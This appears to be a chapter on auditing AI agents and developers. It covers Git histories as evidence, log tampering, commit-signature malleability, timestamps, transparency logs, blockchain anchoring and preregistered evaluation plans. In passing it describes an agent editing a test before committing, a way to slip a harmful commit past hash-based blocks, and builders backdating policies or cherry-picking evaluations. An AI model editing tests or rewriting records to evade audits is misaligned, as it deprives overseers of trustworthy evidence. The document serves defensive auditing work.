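Few firms will put a proxy and a monitor around every agent, and many claims don't require it. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each class of consequential action, sending those actions through a component the agent doesn't control, and routinely comparing the two records. Most firms already have systems that could do this.

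| Action | Possible second writer | What its record can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Mail gateway | Recipient, time and attachment | The sender, if people and agents share an account; documents uploaded through a website |
| Making a payment | Bank or payment processor | Amount, recipient and time | Whether a person inside the firm approved it |
| Changing a server or stored file | Cloud provider's activity log | The account that made the change, and when | Kinds of activity that the customer hasn't chosen to log, often including file reads |
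| Delivering code | Client's test server | Whether that version passes the client's tests | What the agent ran or changed beforehand |

Before relying on one of these records, the auditor should find out who can edit or delete it. A cloud provider writes the activity log, but the customer's administrators may be able to turn off parts of it or delete old entries. If the customer is the builder under audit, the log should go straight to storage that the builder can't administer.

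The two records also need a shared identifier. If an agent makes two €400 payments to the same supplier on one day, the amount and date don't show which log entry belongs to which payment. The agent's log should therefore include the bank's reference number.

A second record can create privacy problems, especially if it contains whole emails or customer files. Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can read them and for how long. For the email policy P-7, the gateway can keep a hash of each attachment instead of the attachment itself.

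Outside services could also write records specifically for audits. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A builder couldn't forge a receipt without the service's private key, but a service that colludes with the builder can sign a false one. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. Figuera also acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue them. A bank or mail provider already keeps records for its own business, so an auditor can ask for those now.

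## Reading a Git history as evidence

To check a company's safety policy, the instructions it gives its chatbot, or its code, an auditor often has only a Git history, which the company usually controls. Banks and mail providers don't keep copies of the policy or the instructions. How much the history can prove depends mostly on whether anyone outside the company kept an earlier copy or hash.

### The fields of a commit

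A Git *repository* holds a project's files and their saved history, and each saved state is a *commit*. Git's description of its data model lists all the fields below except the optional signature. Git identifies each commit by a hash of all its fields, including any signature.

| Field | Contents | Where the contents come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | The hash of a list of all the project's files, which itself contains a hash of each file | Git computes it from the files |
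| Parent | The hash of the previous commit; the first commit has no parent, and a merge has two or more | Git fills it in |
| Author and author date | Who made the change, and when | The settings and clock of the committing machine, or whatever the user types |
| Committer and committer date | Who last saved the commit in its present form, and when | The same |
| Message | A description of the commit | Whoever makes the commit |
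| Signature | A digital signature over all the other fields | The holder of a private key |

In Git's own example, a developer called Maya saves a commit with the message "Add README". Git stores the date as 1759173425, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, which is 3:17 pm on 29 September 2025 in Maya's time zone.

A Git commit stores the state of the files, and Git works out what the commit changed by comparing those files with the ones in its parent. The auditor should read that comparison and treat the commit message as a claim about it. Git allows commits that change no files, so a commit with the message "Ran the safety evaluation" may not have changed any.

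### Editing the first of three commits

Each commit contains its parent's hash, which is computed partly from the hash of the commit before that, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. Suppose a repository holds three commits, and somebody changes only the date of the first, from 6 May to 2 May. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

| Commit | Original date | Original parent | Original hash | New date | New parent | New hash |
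|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add release rule | 6 May | none | a41c | 2 May | none | 7e90 |
| 2. Correct spelling | 8 May | a41c | c83b | 8 May | 7e90 | 15d2 |
| 3. Add contact address | 11 May | c83b | f06e | 11 May | 15d2 | b9a7 |

Every file is the same as before, but all three hashes are different. Git never changes a commit once it exists, so the person has made three new commits rather than edited the first one. They have also moved the *branch*, a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work, from f06e to b9a7.

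The three old commits stay on that person's machine for a while. Git keeps a local log, the *reflog*, of every commit a branch has pointed to. When the reflog entries expire, Git may delete the old commits. Git doesn't pass the reflog on when somebody copies the repository, so an auditor who wants it has to ask for the builder's own machine before the entries expire.

### What an earlier hash proves

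Suppose an auditor wrote down the commit hash f06e in May. If the developer's history still contains that commit in June, every file, message and date up to it is unchanged. If the commit is missing, somebody has rewritten the history or removed the branch that led to it.

An auditor who first copies the repository in June, after the edit, finds b9a7 and a consistent chain behind it. Nothing in that copy refers to f06e. As with a hash-chained log, checking a Git history against itself doesn't reveal whether the party that controls the repository has rewritten it.

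Even in a history that nobody has rewritten, Git records whatever names and dates the committing machine supplies, without checking them. According to Git's manual for the commit command, they come from local settings, and a user can override the author and the author date for a single commit. Other settings can override the committer's name and date.

The two dates in a commit can also differ for harmless reasons. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) examines how long security fixes in Bitcoin took to reach currencies built on copies of its code. The commit dates couldn't be used to measure this because developers often *rebase* such copies, which means reapplying their own commits on top of a newer version of the original. Rebasing keeps the author dates but resets the committer dates to the current time, so each new rebase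 overwrites the previous committer dates. A committer date much later than the author date therefore usually means somebody rebased or amended the commit. Matching dates prove little, since a user can set both. Public repositories contain thousands of commits dated earlier than their parents, many of them made by automated tools.

Work that nobody commits leaves no trace in the history. In the invoicing example, the agent edited a rounding test at 14:01 and ran the tests at 14:02. If it had restored the test before committing, the edit would appear only in the client's ledger and not in the history. Commands, emails and evaluation runs are missing from Git for the same reason, unless somebody commits a record of them.

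The same limit applies to checks on the code. Many teams have Git run a program called a *hook* before each commit, for example to look for passwords. A developer can skip the hook with a single option, and the commit has no field that records whether the hook ran. To verify a claim that every commit passed the check, an auditor therefore needs another record, such as the log of a server that repeats the check.

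### How often public histories are rewritten

To find out whether somebody has rewritten a public history, an auditor needs a copy from before the change. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, keeps such copies for hundreds of millions of projects. Its crawlers revisit each repository from time to time and store a complete snapshot. If a commit later disappears from the project, the earlier snapshot still contains it.

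*Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive snapshots of 111 million Git repositories. In 1.22 million of them, about 1.1%, at least one commit had disappeared between two snapshots.

The paper also reports 8.7 million directly altered commits and 12.5 billion alterations. The first figure counts the oldest missing commits in each rewrite, which somebody changed, moved or removed directly. The second also includes all the later commits that received new hashes as a result. In the three-commit example, there is one directly altered commit and three alterations. Across the study there were more than 1,400 alterations for each directly altered commit, so anyone who quotes 12.5 billion as the number of edits greatly overstates it.

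Many of the alterations were routine. About 38% were on branches for pull requests, which developers often tidy before merging, and almost 10% were on branches belonging to a bot that updates software dependencies. But 11% were on main branches, which other people expect to stay fixed. In 13% of the directly altered commits, the files stayed the same and only details such as the message or a date changed. The committer date changed most often, as it would in an ordinary rebase.

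Of the files in the study, licence files are the most like a safety policy that a company rewrites after the fact. A licence sets out what other people may do with the code. Changing it for future versions is normal, but changing it in old commits can make it look as if the earlier terms never existed. Rapaport and colleagues found altered licence files on the main branches of 32,169 repositories. Most of these alterations renamed, moved or deleted the file. A licence-detection program could identify the terms before and after the change for 65,688 alterations. In 79% of these the change was minor, such as a new version of the same licence or a different name in the copyright line, but in 14%, or roughly 9,200, a completely different licence replaced the old one.

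Developers can also have good reasons to rewrite a history. In about 75,000 repositories, they had removed files whose names suggest passwords or private keys. They were too late to protect the secrets, since the archive still had them, but this shows why an auditor shouldn't treat a missing commit as proof of concealment. The auditor should get the old version and see what changed.

The 1.1% is probably an underestimate even for public repositories, because the method misses changes made and reversed between two visits and counts several rewrites between visits as one. Rewriting was more common in popular projects (3.3% of those with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, against 0.3% of those with one or none), though part of this gap could come from more frequent archiving or longer histories. The figures don't apply to companies' private repositories, which Software Heritage doesn't archive.

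Rapaport and colleagues also built a tool, GitHistorian, that looks up a repository's known alterations. It searches data prepared in advance from the archive, and the study's data end in August 2024. For a later period, the auditor can compare the archive's snapshots with a fresh copy of the repository.

### What a signature on a commit adds

A signature on a commit covers everything in it except the signature itself, including the parent's hash and, through it, the whole earlier history. Suppose an outside reviewer had signed the third commit in the example. Changing the first commit's date would have changed the third commit's parent hash, so the reviewer's signature would no longer have matched. Without the reviewer's key, the person who changed the date could only have left the new third commit unsigned or signed it with another key, and an auditor who expected the reviewer's signature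 would have noticed either one.

The signature shows that the holder of the key signed the commit, but it doesn't confirm the commit's date, because the holder can sign any date. The holder can also rewrite the history and sign it again. An auditor has to distinguish a signature from a "Signed-off-by" line, which is plain text at the end of the commit message that anyone can type.

GitHub, the largest host of Git repositories, checks signatures when commits arrive and puts a "Verified" badge on those that pass. GitHub stores the time of the check in a record that can't be edited, according to its *About commit signature verification*. If the site is independent of the builder, that time is better evidence than the date in the commit. For commits that predate this feature, though, the recorded time may be that of a much later check.

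GitHub's "Verified" badge stays on a commit even if the key's owner later revokes the key. If a thief signed a commit with a stolen key and GitHub checked it before the owner noticed, the commit remains "Verified". The auditor should ask when each key was lost or revoked. A missing signature can have an innocent explanation. When developers use GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button, GitHub creates modified copies of their commits and can't sign the copies for them.

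### Several valid hashes for one signed commit

The same signed content can appear under more than one commit hash. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) showed that somebody without the private key can use a signed commit to make a second one with the same files, parent, names, dates and message, a valid signature and a different hash. GitHub marks both as "Verified" and doesn't indicate that their contents are identical.

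This works because a verifier checks that a commit carries a valid signature, but a signature can have more than one valid form. The commit's hash covers the exact bytes of the signature, so changing the form changes the hash. Ginesin used three methods:

- An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). If *n* is the order of the curve, a public constant, then (*r*, *n* − *s*) is also valid for the same message. The two versions lead to points that mirror each other across the horizontal axis, and the check uses only the horizontal coordinate.
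- For RSA and EdDSA signatures, Ginesin left the signature's value alone and added a small data field to the OpenPGP packet around it. The standard sets aside a region of this packet that the signature doesn't cover.
- For S/MIME signatures, Ginesin wrote the length of one element in two bytes instead of one. GitHub accepted the result, but a strict program on the user's own computer rejected it. The commits made by the first two methods passed local checks as well.

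Ginesin reported the problem to Git in January 2026 and to GitHub in March, and neither had fixed it when the paper appeared in July. The paper doesn't test SSH signatures, which GitHub also accepts.

An auditor who recorded the full hash of a commit can still rely on it to identify exactly those contents, because the attack doesn't let anyone put different files under an existing hash. Git's planned move from SHA-1 to the stronger SHA-256 won't remove the problem, since the attack doesn't depend on a weakness in either hash function. If a commit gets a new hash, the next commit's parent field has to change to match, which breaks the next commit's signature if it has one. So only the most recent signed commit can get a second hash without invalidating a later signature.

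Changing the form of a commit's signature changes the commit's hash but not its files. An attacker can use this to get a harmful commit past tools that block it by hash alone. It could also mislead an auditor into reporting a rewritten history when only the signature's form has changed. To guard against this, the auditor should record the tree's hash as well as the commit's. If the commit's hash later differs, the auditor compares the tree, parent, names, dates and message of the two versions. If they all match and both signatures are valid, nobody has changed the contents.

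### Commits made by AI agents

Git has no field that records whether a person or an AI system wrote a change. Developers record this, if at all, in the author's name or in a *trailer*, a labelled line at the end of the commit message. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" trailer with the agent's name.

A missing trailer is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop normally uses that laptop's Git settings, so its commits carry the developer's name. If Git is set to sign commits automatically and the key is unlocked, the agent's commits also carry the developer's signature, so a signature doesn't show whether a person reviewed the code.

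Later editing can also remove evidence of the agent's part. One Git option makes the person who amends a commit its author. Another copies the author, date and message from a different commit. When developers fold a "fixup" commit into an earlier one, Git normally discards the fixup's message, including any trailer in it. Developers can do all of this without intending to hide the agent's part. Trailers can also be wrong, since anyone can type one, and they don't show how many lines came from the agent.

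Commits an agent makes through its own GitHub account are better evidence. GitHub verifies a bot's signature only if the request came from the authenticated bot and included no custom author, committer or signature details. A verified commit is good evidence that the bot's account created it, but it doesn't identify the model behind the account or show whether a person dictated the change.

A count of trailers therefore can't support a claim such as "AI wrote half of our code" or "people wrote all of our safety checks". It gives a rough minimum for the agent's involvement if the trailers are genuine. To establish more than that, an auditor needs transcripts linked to the commits, as in the git-ai project, and has to check those transcripts against a second record.

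### A policy dated before the release

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model at 17:00 UTC on 1 March. The developer's public GitHub repository contains a safety policy that requires an outside team to test every model before release. The author date and committer date of the commit that added this rule are both 20 February. When asked about the release, the developer says the rule "was in place" beforehand.

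Two outside records are available. GitHub's event log shows that somebody *pushed* the commit (uploaded it to the public repository) on 3 March. Software Heritage has a snapshot from 25 February that doesn't contain it.

1. **Reword the claim.** "In place" could mean that the rule was public or that the company had adopted it internally. The first auditable claim is that the main branch of the public repository contained the rule at 17:00 UTC on 1 March. The second is that the people responsible for the policy had approved the rule by that time.
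2. **Secure a copy.** The builder can still rewrite the repository during the audit, so the auditor copies all of it and lodges the latest hash with an outside party.
3. **Read the commit itself.** The auditor reads both dates, the parent, any signature and the actual change to the policy. If the parent has a committer date of 24 February, at least one of the dates is unreliable.
4. **Get the outside records from their keepers.** The auditor retrieves the snapshot from Software Heritage and the events from GitHub or from GH Archive, a public service that has stored GitHub's public events since 2011. A screenshot from the builder is not a substitute.
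5. **Compare the histories.** If the current history contains the latest commit from the February snapshot, the builder has added to the archived history without changing it. If that commit is missing, the auditor finds out what the builder removed or replaced.
6. **Look for earlier publication.** The same rule could have been public under a different hash, on another branch or on the company's website. The auditor checks every push between 25 February and the release, and confirms that the repository was public throughout, because GitHub's public log doesn't cover private ones.
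7. **Decide each claim separately**, and name the missing record for any claim that remains undecidable.

The snapshot shows only that the commit wasn't in the public repository on 25 February. The event log can show what happened in the four days between then and the release. The first claim is contradicted if the log is complete for those days, no push to the main branch added the rule, and the snapshot's main branch doesn't contain the rule in any form. If part of the log is missing, the claim is undecidable.

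Step 6 can also turn up commits that the builder has since removed. Andreina and colleagues found that GitHub still held commits that rebasing had dropped from a project's visible history, and returned their details to anyone who supplied the hash. They took the hashes from GH Archive. An auditor can try the same method, but shouldn't assume that GitHub will keep every removed commit forever.

These records cannot settle the claim about internal approval. A policy officer may have written the commit on 20 February, had it approved the same day and waited until 3 March to push it. Or somebody may have written it after the release and typed in an earlier date. Both histories would leave the same commit, snapshot and log entry, so by Zhao's argument no sound decision rule can distinguish them. The auditor needs a record of the approval itself, preferably one that somebody outside the company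 received at the time, such as an email to the testing firm that mentions the new rule.

The late push alone isn't a sign of backdating, because developers often keep commits on their own machines for days. Even if the auditor finds that the company approved the rule on 20 February, somebody still has to check whether an outside team tested the model.

### Grok's published prompts

A *system prompt* is the instructions that a builder puts before the user's messages. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up South African politics on the social network X without being asked. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The company said it was now publishing the prompts on GitHub, where the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok" (statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*).

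Some later changes did appear in the public repository. PolitiFact describes an update to the public prompts over the 4 July weekend, with an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A few days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. An auditor with only the public repository might well have blamed that update for the posts.

xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. On the night of 7 July, a change to other code had brought a set of old instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. A post from Grok's account, which Willison (2025) reproduced, identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But that line was not in the history of the published prompts, as Willison,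 in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out.

The repository's history could be entirely accurate and still lack the line, because it recorded only the files xAI chose to publish. The instructions that reached the model came from another part of xAI's software. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would help with forgotten updates, but it would have caught the July change only if xAI published the full prompt as assembled by its software.

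xAI's explanation is also the company's own account, and the public history can neither confirm nor refute it. An auditor would need the change to the other code, the record of its deployment and the full prompts the model received during those 16 hours.

Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable alternative. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, did not show its prompt when asked and produced a reply confirming that it had been instructed not to. Willison first treated this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault. Another user got a prompt from it, but Willison noted that this could have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, possibly found through a search.

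### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a GitHub repository for the text, where the company planned to publish new versions regularly. It would no longer write a blog post about every update, so a reader who wants to know what changed has to compare versions.

OpenAI's repository seems to have a short Git history. An undated copy of its page lists only three commits. The repository also archives released versions as web pages, starting with the second release, on 12 February 2025. An auditor can use these pages to see how a rule changed between releases, but needs another source for the first release. OpenAI does not publish the drafts or internal discussions behind each version.

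Comparing the full texts is worthwhile even when OpenAI describes an update, because the description may omit details that an audit needs. For the version of 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention clearer principles for conversations with teenagers, a new section on capabilities and limits, and "a few other small changes and copy edits", without listing those smaller changes.

Unlike a system prompt, a Model Spec describes intended behaviour, which the models follow imperfectly. When OpenAI tested its models against the document, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI attributes some of the difference to changes in the text since it trained the older models. The auditor therefore has to establish which version applies to which model. A rule in the current version shows what OpenAI wants now, but it may not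 have existed when the company trained the model that the complaint is about.

### Archived safety policies

Many companies publish their safety policies as web pages or PDF files, without a public version history. The auditor can look for dated copies of these in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine. A "last updated" line or a PDF's creation date has the same weakness as a commit date, because the company supplies it.

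Two archived copies can narrow down when a clause appeared. If a copy from 25 February lacks the clause and one from 3 March includes it, the company added it between those dates. If the release was on 1 March, the copies don't show whether the clause was public by then. In the Git case, the push log could show when the clause was published, but a web page usually has no public equivalent. The auditor would have to ask the company for its web server's records, or find a customer or journalist who saved the page between those dates.

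The auditor also has to check that each copy is complete. An archive may save a page but miss a linked PDF, or text that loads only when a reader clicks a heading. If the February copy lacks the section where the clause would appear, it can't show that the clause was absent from the policy. Someone who expects to audit a company can avoid much of this work by saving its policies when they appear and submitting their hashes to a timestamping service or public log.

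## Fixing the date and content of records with outside parties

A developer that controls every copy of a record can alter the record and recompute its hashes. Zhang (2026) concedes in *Right to History* that even a tamper-evident log designed for AI agents has this weakness. The remedy is to deposit a hash with an outside party soon after the record is created.

The cheapest way to fix the date and content of records is to email their hash to the client or the auditor every evening. This works for anyone who trusts the recipient, but not for a regulator or court that suspects the recipient of helping the builder. Other methods use parties with less reason to help the builder, or spread the trust over several parties. None of these methods shows that a record was true or complete when the builder submitted it.

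### Trusted timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) first describes a service that keeps a dated copy of each customer's document. Such a service can read the documents, needs a lot of storage and may lose its copies. The paper proposes sending the service only the document's hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back, and doesn't need to store anything.

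Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the internet standard for this exchange, known as RFC 3161:

1. The builder sends a *timestamp authority* the record's hash, the name of the hash function and usually a random number.
2. The authority returns a signed *token* with the same hash and random number, a serial number and the time. It may also state how accurate its clock is.
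3. The builder checks the token and stores it with the record.

An auditor later hashes the record, compares the result with the token and checks the authority's signature. If both checks pass, this exact record existed at the stated time. The token doesn't identify who asked for it, and the record may be much older than the token. Haber and Stornetta therefore regard a timestamp only as evidence that nobody has backdated the document. In the earlier safety policy case, a token from 20 February would have shown that the rule existed before the release, but not that anyone had approved it.

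Clock accuracy matters when the order of two events is in dispute. If the tokens for an approval and a payment are one second apart, and each is accurate to within one second, the auditor can't tell which event came first. The gap normally has to exceed the sum of the two margins, which here is two seconds.

A dishonest authority can sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta proposed two defences. In the first, each certificate includes data from the previous customer's request, so a backdated certificate would have to fit between certificates that other customers already hold. The service and its client could still forge a whole chain if they made it longer than any challenger would bother to follow. In the second, the document's hash selects several people at random from a directory, and each of them signs the date. If a tenth of the people are dishonest and the hash selects ten, a forger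 would have to try about ten billion hashes to find one that selects only dishonest people. RFC 3161 requires neither defence, but a builder can get some protection by using two unrelated authorities.

### Merkle trees

Requesting a token for every record is wasteful when an agent logs thousands of actions an hour. A *Merkle tree* combines many records into a single hash, the *root*, so the builder has to submit only the root. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) applied such trees to timestamps and suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies that would be very hard to alter.

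Suppose an agent's log holds eight records, r1 to r8. A program builds the tree in four steps:

1. It hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. It does the same again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes those two together, which gives the root.

To prove later that r3 was in the log, the builder gives the auditor r3 and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes r3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the lodged root, r3 was among the eight records and nobody has changed it. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven records.

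This is an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes. A public log run by Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, closed with 144,660,325 entries. A proof for any of them needs at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

An inclusion proof can't show that a record is absent. To establish that the log contains no deletion of customer data, the auditor needs all eight records. The proof also doesn't show that an entry is the latest of its kind, as Valsorda notes about a log of encryption keys in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. A builder could therefore prove that a safety policy is in a log without mentioning that a weaker version replaced it a week later.

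A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the builder lodged a root when the log had six records, and another when it had eight. The old root is the hash of h1234 and h56. The builder supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor makes two calculations:

- Combining h1234 with h56 must give the old root.
- Combining h56 with h78 gives h5678, and combining h1234 with that must give the new root.

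Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six records are the same in both trees. If the builder had changed r2 in between, h1234 would be different, and no set of three hashes would produce both roots.

### Public logs

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency. A browser accepts a website as genuine because a certificate authority has vouched for the site's key in a certificate. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public, append-only logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. The logs don't prevent bad certificates from being issued, so they help only if someone checks them.

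These logs accept only certificates that trace back to an authority they recognise, so a developer can't use them to record a safety policy. But Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor that accepts signatures on other files. The developer signs the policy and submits the signature with the policy's hash, and Rekor returns an inclusion proof.

The date of a Rekor entry needs more care than its content. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, version 1 takes the time from Rekor's own clock and leaves it out of the Merkle tree, so the time can change without detection. With version 2, the user's software gets a token from a separate timestamp authority. Sigstore had planned to make version 2 the default but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. A builder that needs to prove a date should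 therefore choose version 2 or get its own token.

Builders should also keep the inclusion proof and the log's signed root with the record, because public logs close. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore says it will freeze each version 2 log shortly after starting its successor. McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt CT Log Changes*, announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down some of its 2025 certificate logs. Another log went offline the same month, although Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reported that its archive was still available for download.

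### Why a public log needs witnesses

The operator of a log can keep two versions of it, showing an auditor one with the builder's policy and everyone else one without it. Each version has valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a *split view* defeats their audits, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

A *witness* is an outside party that stores the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness signs it only if a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the version it last signed. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures. Witnesses don't check what the entries contain, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, so someone else still has to check them.

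In Valsorda's log, two of three witnesses have to sign each root, which adds less than a second. If all three are honest, two conflicting versions can't both get enough signatures, because any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, and an honest witness won't sign both versions. But a single dishonest witness can sign one version with the first honest witness and the other version with the second, and neither honest witness will see a conflict.

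Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of its three witnesses. A reader who doesn't trust Geomys should require signatures from both other witnesses. In general, if *q* of *n* witnesses must sign, any two groups of signers share at least 2*q* − *n* members. That number has to be larger than the number of witnesses who might be dishonest.

Auditors should count witnesses by independent organisation, not by machine. Transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices in the hands of trusted custodians, but one team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for all of them. The supply of witnesses is also still developing. Transparency.dev and IPng's *Certificate Transparency* both list a staging service in operation and a production service in preparation. An auditor should check which witnesses signed a particular root before relying on it.

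### Anchoring on a public blockchain

A *public blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together under fixed rules, so that no single operator can change an accepted entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses one to anchor logs of agents' actions. The recorder links the actions in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over, for example, every 100 of them. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's anchor and writes only the resulting 32-byte anchor to the blockchain, not the actions themselves. If somebody later removes a whole batch, the next anchor won't match.

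The researchers tested the recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 actions. The hash chain and Merkle trees alone exposed every edit or deletion of a single entry. The researchers also recorded a second, internally valid history, as a builder would if it wanted to rewrite its own log. Only the blockchain anchors exposed this, and they did so in all ten trials.

The researchers estimated costs by measuring the computation each anchor needs on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices. The table shows the cost of anchoring 100,000 actions on the Ethereum blockchain or on a *layer 2*, a cheaper network that processes transactions in batches and settles them on Ethereum.

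| Actions per anchor | Time to fill a batch, at one action a second | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The layer 2 is 3,000 times cheaper only because the researchers assumed a price 3,000 times lower for the same computation, so the figures are illustrative. The times depend on how often the agent acts. An agent that takes one action a minute would need 100 minutes to fill a batch of 100, and until then anyone who controls the machine could rewrite the batch. A builder should therefore also anchor after a fixed time, even if the batch isn't full.

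*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that only a blockchain lets two companies in a dispute check a record without agreeing on an intermediary beforehand. But the companies still have to know which account belongs to the builder. A builder with two accounts could anchor two histories and later name the more convenient one. The contract or a public notice should therefore name the account before the agent starts work, which is also a kind of advance agreement. The researchers didn't test the blockchain against a timestamp authority or a public log, and they accept that either may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on an auditor.

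| Method | Whom the reader must trust | Cost | Delay | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash emailed to the client or auditor | The recipient | Almost none | Until the builder's next email | Nothing |
| Timestamp authority | The authority, including its clock and its key | Free or low | Usually seconds | Nothing; the authority sees only a hash |
| Public log without witnesses | The log's operator | Free or low | A few seconds with Rekor version 2 | The hash, and often the signer's identity |
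| Public log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Free or low | Under a second more in Valsorda's log | The same |
| Blockchain anchor | The network's rules and continued operation | $0.23 to $23 per 100,000 actions on a layer 2, at assumed prices | 10 seconds to 17 minutes at one action a second, plus confirmation by the network | The hash, the account and the time |

A sensible arrangement for most builders is to build a Merkle tree over each day's records, get timestamp tokens for its root from two authorities, and record the root in a public log. A blockchain is more useful when agents from different companies deal with each other and the companies share no auditor.

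### Lodging an evaluation plan before the results exist

Timestamps can also support claims about how a company tests its models. Suppose a company announces that a new model passed a test of whether it can carry out cyberattacks. The announcement means little if the company chose the pass mark after seeing the scores. To rule that out, the company can lodge a hash of its evaluation plan with an outside party before testing. In this example, the plan specifies the model version, the harness, a pool of 5,000 tasks, the scoring rules and the grounds for excluding a run. The model passes if it solves fewer than 10% of 200 tasks drawn from the pool.

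1. On 3 June the builder adds a long random value to the plan, hashes the result and gets a timestamp token for the hash.
2. On 4 June an outside party publishes a random number, which selects the 200 tasks by a rule in the plan.
3. On 10 June the builder runs the test.
4. On 20 June the builder publishes the plan, the random value, the token and all the results. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the token.

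The random value in step 1 keeps the plan secret until publication. Without it, a competitor who knew the builder's usual template could hash versions with different pass marks until one matched.

Step 2 is necessary because the token shows only that the plan existed by 3 June. The builder could have run the test in May and written a plan to fit the results. As Bayer and colleagues explain, showing that something happened after a certain moment requires information that nobody could have predicted before it. The builder couldn't have picked the 200 tasks to suit the model, but it may still have tried all 5,000 in May, so the auditor should ask about earlier runs.

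A developer can still cheat by timestamping many test plans and publishing only one that turned out well. Suppose a model doesn't meet the safety standard, but each plan gives it a 10% chance of passing by luck. With 20 independent plans, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The published plan would have a genuine token, dated before the test. Outsiders couldn't find out about the other 19, because the tokens don't identify the developer and RFC 3161 doesn't require the timestamping authority to publish them.

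To prevent this, the builder can agree in advance to file every plan in one numbered register that an outside party keeps, and to publish each plan and its results by a fixed date. The auditor then reports on all 20 plans and ignores any test whose plan isn't in the register. A public log with witnesses could serve as the register if the builder always uses the same named account.

The builder may claim to have lost one of the plans. Valsorda warns of a similar problem with keys, where a lost original looks exactly like a withheld one. The auditor doesn't have to decide which it is, and can report that the builder failed to publish the plan. An honest builder can protect itself by depositing an encrypted copy and its key with separate outside parties. The register won't show tests that the builder ran without lodging a plan, so the auditor needs records of computing jobs or of calls to the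 model to find them.

### Lost keys and late anchors

Someone who steals a timestamp authority's private key can sign tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues therefore warn that nobody can trust any token signed with that key, even one issued before the theft. A second token from another authority solves the problem, and the compromised authority's list of the tokens it issued may also help.

Tokens also become less secure over time, because computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses in algorithms. The builder should get a new token before the old method fails, and it should cover both the record and the old token. Haber and Stornetta first suggested renewing the old token alone, which Bayer and colleagues corrected. If someone later learns how to make two documents with the same old hash, the old token will fit both, and renewing it alone won't show which was the original.

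A developer can also lose the keys to its encrypted records. The anchors then prove that the records existed, but nobody can read them. Since that could suit a developer with something to hide, the contract should require that a third party hold a copy of the keys.

Anchoring too rarely gives the builder time to rewrite its records. If an agent deletes a customer's data on 9 June and the next anchor is due on 30 June, the builder has three weeks to change the log, and the anchor will then protect the altered version. *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that an operator may also delay an anchor on purpose. The contract should therefore set a schedule, and the auditor should run a program that reports every missed anchor. A daily anchor is probably enough for policies, but an agent that makes payments needs one every few minutes.

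### Deleting personal data while keeping its hash

Data protection law may require a builder to delete personal data, but an append-only log or a blockchain can't drop an entry. The usual answer is to publish only hashes and delete the original record. In the eight-record example, the builder could delete r4 and keep h4, which the proof for r3 still needs.

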